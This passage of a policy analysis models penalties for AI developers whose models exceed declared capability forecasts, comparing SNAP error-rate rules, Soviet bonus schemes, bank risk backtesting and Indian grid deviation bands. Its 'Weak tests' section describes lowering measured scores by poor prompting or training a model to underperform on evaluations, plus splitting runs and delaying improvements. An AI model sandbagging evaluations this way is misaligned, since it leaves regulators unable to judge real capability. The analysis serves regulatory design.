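The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026), so the 105% line is about 11.15%. The state estimates come from small samples and have an average standard error of about 1.1 percentage points (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026, *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*). A typical state's estimate would therefore have to reach roughly 13% before the state failed the test. Alaska's, with a standard error of 3.9 points, would have to reach about 18%.

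In 2025 Congress added fixed tiers, which don't depend on the national rate or the sampling error. Under the schedule in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026), a state pays nothing if its error rate is below 6%, 5% of its benefit costs if the rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. The older liability still applies. The table applies both rules to a state that issues $1 billion in benefits, has a typical standard error and gets the same estimate two years in a row.

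| Estimated error rate | Older rule | Tiers enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | $0 | $0 |
| 6.1% | $0 | $50 million |
| 7.9% | $0 | $50 million |
| 8.1% | $0 | $100 million |
| 10.1% | $0 | $150 million |
| 14% | $8 million | $150 million, after a temporary delay |

The tiers are two points wide, while a typical 95% confidence interval spans more than four points. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculated how often a new sample would put each state in a different tier. Illinois, with an estimated rate of 9.91% in fiscal 2023, had a 51% chance of the 10% tier and a 46% chance of the 15% tier. For a state with $1 billion in benefits, the difference between those tiers is $50 million. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, 43 states had rates in at least two different tiers. Bauer and Schanzenbach conclude that a state can't count on better administration to lower its bill, which defeats much of the purpose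 of charging it.

Supporters of the tiers reasonably object that the older rule's penalties are small. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *GOP's new landmark bill forces states to pay for costly food stamp*, the chairmen of the two congressional agriculture committees called them "slap-on-the-wrist" penalties. In the table, a state that misspends $140 million owes $8 million under that rule. But Congress could have raised the 10% multiplier and kept the statistical test. The tiers are due to begin in October 2027, but they may start later. *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that committee leaders unveiled a farm bill on December 6, 2026, that would postpone the tiers until fiscal 2030.

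The older rule also shows the danger of a relative standard. Only nine states had error rates below 6% in fiscal 2025, yet a state at the national average of 10.62% owes nothing under that rule. If every state's error rate rises, the penalty threshold rises too. Each state's errors also count towards the national rate, so a state that issues an eighth of all benefits raises its own threshold by 0.13 points for every point it adds to its error rate. The effect would be larger with five frontier developers of equal weight.

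The rule on excuses is worth copying. A state can ask for relief after an unusual event such as a hurricane or a strike, but only for the part of the liability that the event caused. If the state can't work out that part, eCFR multiplies the affected counties' share of benefits by the share of the year affected. For example, a hurricane that disrupts for four months the counties that account for 30% of benefits cancels 10% of the liability. An AI regulator could likewise excuse only the part of a miss caused by a new training method, instead of arguing about whether to excuse all of it.

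### Whose errors count as honest

All these methods start from a record of honest errors, but developers' past declarations, the most natural source, may not be honest because developers gain by declaring too little. If they all declare one doubling too little, their errors average one doubling, and the correction for bias moves the edge of the band from 1.645 to 2.645 doublings. A developer that declares one doubling too little then has a 5% chance of exceeding the band, the same as an honest developer had before. If developers declare two doublings too little in the following years, the band will eventually move again.

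Outsiders don't have this motive, but they know less. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analyzed, some respondents predicted scores on RE-Bench above its theoretical maximum of about 1.82. Others forecast software-repair scores from a baseline of 55%, probably because the organizers took several weeks to update the figure after OpenAI's o3 had reached 71.7%. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high" in 2025, which it did.

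A band based on outsiders' errors would probably be too generous. Suppose their errors have a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings and a developer's own errors have one of 0.7. A 95% band based on outsiders' errors would extend 2.14 doublings above the forecast, but one based on the developer's errors would extend only 1.15. With the wider band, the developer could understate its forecast by almost one doubling and still exceed the band only 5% of the time.

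It may be best for the regulator to take the spread of errors from developers' declarations and the average bias from outsiders, who gain nothing from a low forecast. If every developer shades its forecast by the same amount, the average error changes but the spread doesn't. Uneven shading would distort the spread somewhat. If half the developers were honest and half shaded by a doubling, the spread would rise from 1 to 1.12 doublings, which would widen the band by about 0.2 doublings.

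The regulator should drop a forecast from the record only if an inquiry has found it dishonest. The most suspicious forecasts are the largest misses, and many of those are honest. If the regulator dropped every miss above 1.645 doublings from a record of honest forecasts, the next band would be 1.37 doublings wide and would penalize 8.5% of honest developers. If it did this every time it set the band, the band would keep shrinking.

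The best reference forecasts would come from people who have inside information but don't benefit from a low forecast, such as outside experts who read the developer's file before training or, eventually, Abaluck's automated evaluators. A legislature could also remove most of the reason to understate forecasts by starting with a trial period in which they don't affect developers' duties. Three years of forecasts from five developers would give the regulator 15 forecast errors. But if half the variance were shared, those errors would provide only about as much information as five independent ones, for which the tolerance factor is 4.20.

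## How a penalty changes what developers declare and measure

The average penalties calculated so far are for a developer that declares its median forecast or a fixed amount below it. A developer that treats the declaration as a business decision will declare whichever figure costs it least, and that figure depends on the penalty.

### The cheapest declaration

Let a be the cost of the duties that come with each extra doubling declared, and k the penalty for each doubling by which the model exceeds the declaration. If a developer declares slightly more, it pays a on the extra amount for certain. It saves k on that amount only if the model goes on to exceed the declaration. Declaring more is worthwhile as long as k times the chance of exceeding the declaration is greater than a. The cheapest declaration, d, is the point at which they are equal:

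P(result > d) = a / k

In the running example, a is $20 million and k is $100 million, so the developer declares the 80th percentile of its forecast, the level it has a 20% chance of exceeding. That level is 0.84 doublings above the median, or about 29 hours if the median is 16 hours. Declaring 29 hours instead of 16 costs the developer $16.8 million more in duties but cuts its average penalty from $39.9 million to $11.2 million, so it saves $11.9 million overall.

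Strict liability at this rate therefore doesn't lead developers to declare their median forecasts. That is a drawback if the regulator wants to use the declaration as a prediction, but it may be an advantage if the declaration sets the level of precautions. If each doubling without precautions causes $100 million of expected harm, being unprepared costs five times as much as preparing, and a developer should prepare for more capability than its median forecast.

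The percentile also depends on a, which differs between developers and changes over time. If a competitor is close behind and the delay from the duties raises the duties' cost to $60 million per doubling, the developer declares its 40th percentile, about 13 hours. If the cost rises above $100 million, the developer declares the lowest level the law allows.

### How developers absorb a band

With a tolerance band of width c, penalties begin at d + c, so the condition becomes

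P(result > d + c) = a / k

The right-hand side is unchanged, so d + c must equal the old declaration, and the new declaration, d, is lower by c. With the example band of 1.645 doublings, the cheapest declaration falls from 0.84 doublings above the median to 0.80 below it. The table shows the cheapest declaration under several designs, with rates and penalties in millions of dollars.

| Design | Rate per doubling | Cheapest declaration | Distance from median in doublings | Chance of a penalty | Average penalty |
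|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 100 | 29 hours | +0.84 | 20% | 11.2 |
| Band, excess only | 100 | 9 hours | −0.80 | 20% | 11.2 |
| Band, excess only | 400 | 16 hours | 0 | 5% | 8.4 |
| Band, excess only | 504 | 17 hours | +0.11 | 4% | 8.1 |
| Band, whole miss | 100 | 17 hours | +0.05 | 4% | 9.2 |

In the second row, the band saves the developer $32.9 million in duties but gives no protection from penalties, because they still begin at 29 hours. The chance that the model turns out stronger than its precautions rises from 20% to 79%.

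With the band, a developer that declares what it believes has only a 5% chance of a penalty. But its total costs are $7.0 million higher per model than those of an identical competitor that declares 9 hours.

A regulator can correct this by raising the rate. For the median to be the cheapest declaration, the rate must equal the cost of duties divided by the acceptable share of false penalties, which here is $20 million / 0.05, or $400 million. The roughly fivefold rate of $504 million, which restored the original deterrent against a full doubling of shading, moves the cheapest declaration slightly above the median. Charging for the whole miss at the basic rate has a similar effect but brings back the cliff and the disputes about measurement.

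Without a band, a rate of only $40 million would make the median the cheapest forecast to declare. If the regulator has misjudged the cost of the duties and it is really $30 million per doubling, the developer declares 0.67 doublings below its median without a band and only 0.21 below with one. If the regulator has instead misjudged the spread of the developer's honest errors and it is really 0.7 doublings, the developer still declares its median without a band but declares 0.49 doublings below it with one. A regulator that knows the cost of the duties better than the spread of honest errors should therefore prefer a penalty without a band.

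The law could also specify which percentile a developer must declare. If it requires the median, a developer whose internal median is 16 hours can't lawfully declare 9. Enforcing this requires someone to read the sealed file, so it works best alongside a fault test. Alternatively, the law could require the 95th percentile, drop the band and attach the duties to that higher figure. For an honest developer, the penalty would then begin at the same point as under a median with the example band.

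If a legislature wants to keep the band and the basic rate, it can add a safety buffer as wide as the band. A strategic developer would still declare 9 hours, but it would have to prepare for 29. The declaration would be a poor forecast, but it would no longer reduce the developer's duties.

### Bonuses for Soviet managers

In the 1970s the Soviet Union used a scheme with the same mathematics to try to get realistic production plans from factory managers. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) explains that managers earned bonuses for exceeding their targets, so they had a reason to persuade planners that they could produce very little. The planners needed accurate figures because other factories depended on the output.

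Under the reform, which began in 1971, planners proposed a target and a bonus, and the factory could choose a different target. Each unit the factory added to the target raised the bonus by β. Each unit it produced above the target added a smaller amount, α, and each unit of shortfall subtracted a larger amount, γ. In an invented example, α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13 roubles, and the planners propose 100 units and a bonus of 1,000 roubles. A manager who is certain of producing 120 units gets 1,200 roubles by choosing 120 as the target, and 1,140 by choosing either 100 or 140.

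If the manager isn't certain, Weitzman shows that the best target satisfies

P(output ≥ target) = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

The Soviet instructions set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. When both gaps are exactly 30%, as in the example, the best target is the median.

The forecast penalty is a special case of this bonus. A developer loses a for each doubling it declares and k for each doubling above its declaration, and loses nothing more if the model falls short. Setting β = −a, α = −k and γ = 0 in Weitzman's formula gives a / k.

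His advice on choosing the coefficients therefore applies to AI too. Each should reflect the real cost or benefit to society of what it applies to: a promised unit, an unexpected unit or a shortfall. Developers already pay for their precautions, so the regulator's main task is to match k to the harm from an undeclared doubling.

Weitzman also finds that managers who dislike risk choose safer, lower targets. An AI developer is penalized when its model performs better than forecast, so a developer that dislikes risk would declare above its 80th percentile. Snowberger (1977), in a comment also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extends the analysis of risk aversion and managers' effort.

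A charge for over-declaring is the counterpart of γ. If a developer pays g for each doubling by which its model falls short of the declaration, the best declaration satisfies

P(result > d) = (a + g) / (k + g)

In the running example, setting g to $60 million makes the median the best declaration without changing the basic rate. But the developer then pays for errors in both directions, and its average payment rises from $11.2 million to $63.8 million.

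The charge would also affect what a developer does after a training run falls short of its forecast. In Weitzman's model, a factory about to miss its target makes an extra effort whenever the effort costs less than γ, which is what Soviet planners wanted. An AI developer whose model was one doubling short could likewise avoid a $60 million charge by training it further, so a safety regulator would be giving companies a financial incentive to make their models more capable.

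### Banks that forecast too cautiously, until they didn't

Banks have made forecasts under threat of penalty for much longer than AI developers have. The Basel rules allow a bank's losses to exceed its forecast on four days a year without penalty. If banks used this full allowance, they would forecast lower losses, hold less capital and exceed their forecasts on more than the two or three days a year expected from an accurate model.

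Canada's six largest banks, by contrast, overstated their risk by an estimated 19% to 79%, according to *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008). Over the 7,354 trading days examined, accurate forecasts would have led to about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two.

This caution meant that the banks had to hold extra capital. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (Wang and Deng, 2006), an earlier thesis on the same banks, suggests that the banks were avoiding any risk of punishment by the regulator. It also notes that investors and customers may treat an exception as a warning sign. Pérignon and his coauthors also point to a technical cause: the banks underestimated how far losses in one business offset gains in another.

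The penalty alone can't explain such caution, since a bank with an accurate model already stays in the green zone about 89% of the time. Publicity may matter more. An AI developer whose model far exceeds its declaration might get bad press, but the result would please some investors, so it is hard to say whether publicity would push declarations up or down.

The caution also disappeared when conditions changed. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large American banks. Before June 2007, most had almost no exceptions, and their average forecasts were roughly twice as high as needed. During the financial crisis, all five had too many exceptions, often close together. Over the whole period, four of the five had an exception rate close to the intended 1%, because years of excessive caution offset the crisis. A regulator that checked only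 the long-run average would have missed both errors. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute the change to models that adapted too slowly.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) finds signs that some under-reporting was deliberate. The study used 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's own capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a fall in the bank's share price, and when the financial system was under stress.

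The ratio a / k predicts this. Capital is most expensive for a bank that has little of it, so a rises and the forecast falls. The equivalent in AI is a developer that is short of money or afraid of falling behind its competitors. Its declaration would be least reliable when it was most tempted to skip precautions, and a fixed penalty rate would not prevent that.

Begley and colleagues also found that banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just inside the green zone. A likely reason is that a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions. A bank with five exceptions may also have a worse model than one with four, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference. The finding is direct evidence for penalties that rise steadily rather than jump.

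### Generators that schedule strategically

Wind and solar generators often have to tell the grid operator in advance how much power they will deliver, and pay if they deliver more or less. If a surplus costs u per unit and a shortfall costs v, a generator too small to affect prices does best to schedule the amount it has this chance of exceeding:

v / (u + v)

If a wind generator were charged €5 for a surplus and €15 for a shortfall, it would schedule the amount it has a 75% chance of exceeding, which is well below its median. This requires a forecast of the whole range of possible outputs. *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson et al., 2007) shows that wind producers with such a forecast can earn more than those with only a single best estimate. So a generator's schedule isn't necessarily its best guess, and the same would be true of a developer's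 declared capability.

India narrowed its tolerance band for solar and hybrid plants from ±10% to ±5% on April 1, 2026, and its band for wind from ±15% to ±10%, according to *Order in Petition No. 9/SM/2025* (2026) from CERC, the country's central electricity regulator. The regulator will also gradually change how it calculates the percentage. If a solar plant with 100 megawatts of available capacity schedules 20 megawatts and delivers 26, the error is now 6% of capacity. From April 2031 the regulator will divide by the schedule instead, and the same error will count as 30%.

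Grid-India, the system operator, simulated the changes with data from 16 plants over 41 weeks. According to Power Peak Digest, solar plants had kept within the old limits 74% to 84% of the time, and that share fell significantly under the narrower band. Generators' groups told the regulator that their revenue losses could rise six- to eightfold. The regulator replied that generators had been able to improve their forecasts since 2015 and that consumers would otherwise pay for the errors, but it slowed the change in the calculation.

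A wind producers' association objected that the simulation assumed generators would not change their schedules in response to the penalty. If they do, they will lose less than the simulation suggests, and their schedules may become less useful as forecasts. A study that applies a proposed AI penalty to old forecasts would have the same weakness.

How India's generators respond may not be clear for a while. Several associations have challenged the rules in the Delhi High Court, and the regulator's order bars coercive enforcement while the court's interim orders are in force. The regulator has also decided to end the special treatment of wind and solar for future projects. Energetica India's *CERC Brings Future Wind-Solar Sellers Under General Seller Deviation Rules* (2026) reports that this applies to projects with bids from January 2027 onward and to other projects that start operating from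 January 2029 onward, so that developers can include the cost in their plans.

India's bands cover errors in both directions, but a two-sided band would not stop an AI developer from lowering its declaration to take advantage of the band. If a developer paid $100 million for each doubling beyond the example band on either side, its cheapest declaration would be 0.83 doublings below its median forecast, slightly lower than with a one-sided band. Declaring less would still reduce its duties, and a model declared that low would almost never fall short of its declaration by more than the width of the band.

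### Declarations too high to be useful

Raising the penalty rate increases declarations only slowly as long as a higher declaration costs the developer something. Without a band, raising the rate tenfold to $1 billion per doubling would move the cheapest declaration from 29 hours to about 66.

But real duties will probably have a top tier, and a developer already in it can declare more without taking on further duties. In the formula, a is then zero, so the developer's best choice is to declare as much as the law allows. The developers of the most capable models are the most likely to be in this position. They would have to take every precaution, but the regulator would learn nothing about what their coming models could do and could not prepare its tests.

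A charge for over-declaring fixes this. With a at zero and the basic rate, a charge of $25 million per doubling of shortfall would bring the declaration back to the 80th percentile. The drawback, which follows from Weitzman's model, is that a developer that falls short would again have a reason to train further. A regulator could instead ask top-tier developers for a separate median forecast and use it only for planning. With no money at stake, developers would have no reason to distort the forecast, but little reason to work hard on it.

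### Weak tests

A developer can also reduce its penalty by lowering the measured result. Hiding half a doubling from the tester has the same effect as a band half a doubling wide. The developer lowers its declaration by that amount and saves $10 million in duties, with no change in its average penalty. The regulator also doesn't learn the model's real ability, so it won't impose the missing precautions. If developers run their own tests, a penalty for exceeding a forecast could therefore leave a regulator worse informed than no penalty would.

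A test can easily become too lenient, as has happened at banks. A bank's daily forecast covers losses on the investments it already holds, so a proper check leaves out fees, commissions and profits from trading during the day, which usually make losses look smaller. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010) examined the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008 and found that fewer than 6% used data without these items. Those banks averaged 6.12 exceptions, or days when losses exceeded the forecast, against 3.18 for the whole sample. The paper estimates that supervisors' tests would reject 23.5% of the models using clean data, but only 10.8% when fees and daytime trading are included.

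These banks weren't necessarily cheating. The American rules of the 1990s defined an exception using the contaminated figures, and European rules left the choice to national authorities. The extra income didn't always reduce exceptions. At La Caixa, a large Spanish bank, it cut them from eight to three in 2007 but raised them from five to nine in 2008, when daytime trading was unusually volatile.

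Frésard and colleagues suggest that regulators either specify the data or let each bank choose, provided that its forecast and its test cover the same income. Fixing an AI model's tools and computing power before training serves the same purpose. Clear definitions can create extra work, however. When regulators proposed clean data in 2006, most of the American banks that responded agreed that it made more sense but said that it would be extremely burdensome.

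An AI developer could follow the definitions and still lower its model's score by using poor prompts or training the model to do badly on the test. An independent tester can check for this by comparing the score with internal records of what staff use the model for. If engineers routinely give a model week-long tasks, a measured task length of 16 hours needs explaining. Independent testing adds a delay of at least a week or two and gives outsiders access to an unreleased model, which slightly increases the risk of theft.

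### Delayed improvements and divided runs

A developer can also lower the score by delaying improvements. Suppose a model has already exceeded its declaration, and a new set of tools would add half a doubling. The developer saves $50 million by holding the tools back until after the scoring date, so it will wait whenever waiting costs less than that.

Soviet managers similarly held back some output because planners used this year's output to set next year's target, a problem that economists call the ratchet effect. Weitzman thought the reform reduced the effect by fixing the terms for five years, but didn't remove it. A lecture at the Athens University of Economics and Business attributes the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet effect, though it gives little evidence. An AI regulator would create the same problem if it used one model's measured level as the default declaration for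 the next. It could fix its terms for several years, but an unexpected advance would make them out of date.

To discourage developers from postponing improvements, the regulator could score the model again six months later and charge for any gain from work that the developer had planned before the first test. The sealed file would list those plans. Developers would then wait longer to learn what they owed, and they would have a reason to leave plans out of the file. The law is also meant to encourage some delays, such as when a developer holds back an improvement until it has filed a new declaration and strengthened its security.

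A developer can also split one training run into two and declare each separately. Suppose a single run would take a model declared at 16 hours to 128 hours, a miss of three doublings. The developer could stop the first run when the model reaches 45 hours, declare 45 hours for the second run, and then reach 128 hours, missing by 1.5 doublings each time. The penalties below are in millions of dollars.

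| Design | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no band | 300 | 300 |
| Band, excess only, at $504 million per doubling | 683 | 0 |
| Curve rising with the square of the miss | 718 | 359 |

Only the straight line gives no reason to split. Under the band, splitting removes the penalty completely, because both misses fall within 1.645 doublings.

Scaling the band to how far ahead a forecast looks would be fairer than adding up the misses of all runs that start from the same weights, which would punish developers that honestly updated their forecasts halfway. Under the earlier model of how errors grow, a forecast six months ahead has a spread of about 0.7 doublings, which justifies a band of 1.15. The penalties for the two runs would then total about $351 million. The regulator would need a separate record of errors for short forecasts and rules on when a run begins.

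### Credit for reporting early

A developer often learns during training that its model exceeds the capabilities it declared. If the developer reports this immediately, the missing precautions can start months before the official test. Begley and colleagues summarize a 1994 result by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that offenders may choose to report themselves if the certain penalty for doing so is lower than the one they risk by staying silent.

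A lower penalty for misses that developers report themselves can't make up for a weak test. Suppose the regulator halves the penalty for a miss reported before the test, so that reporting a miss of one doubling costs $50 million instead of $100 million. A developer that thinks it has a 60% chance of hiding the doubling from the tester expects to lose only $40 million by staying silent, so it won't report.

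The credit for reporting a miss also weakens the incentive to declare enough in the first place. If developers always notice a miss in time to report it, they effectively pay $50 million per doubling, and without a band the cheapest declaration falls from 29 hours to 19. A credit of one fifth would keep the cheapest declaration at about 25 hours, but it would persuade developers to report only if they thought their chance of hiding the miss was below 20%.
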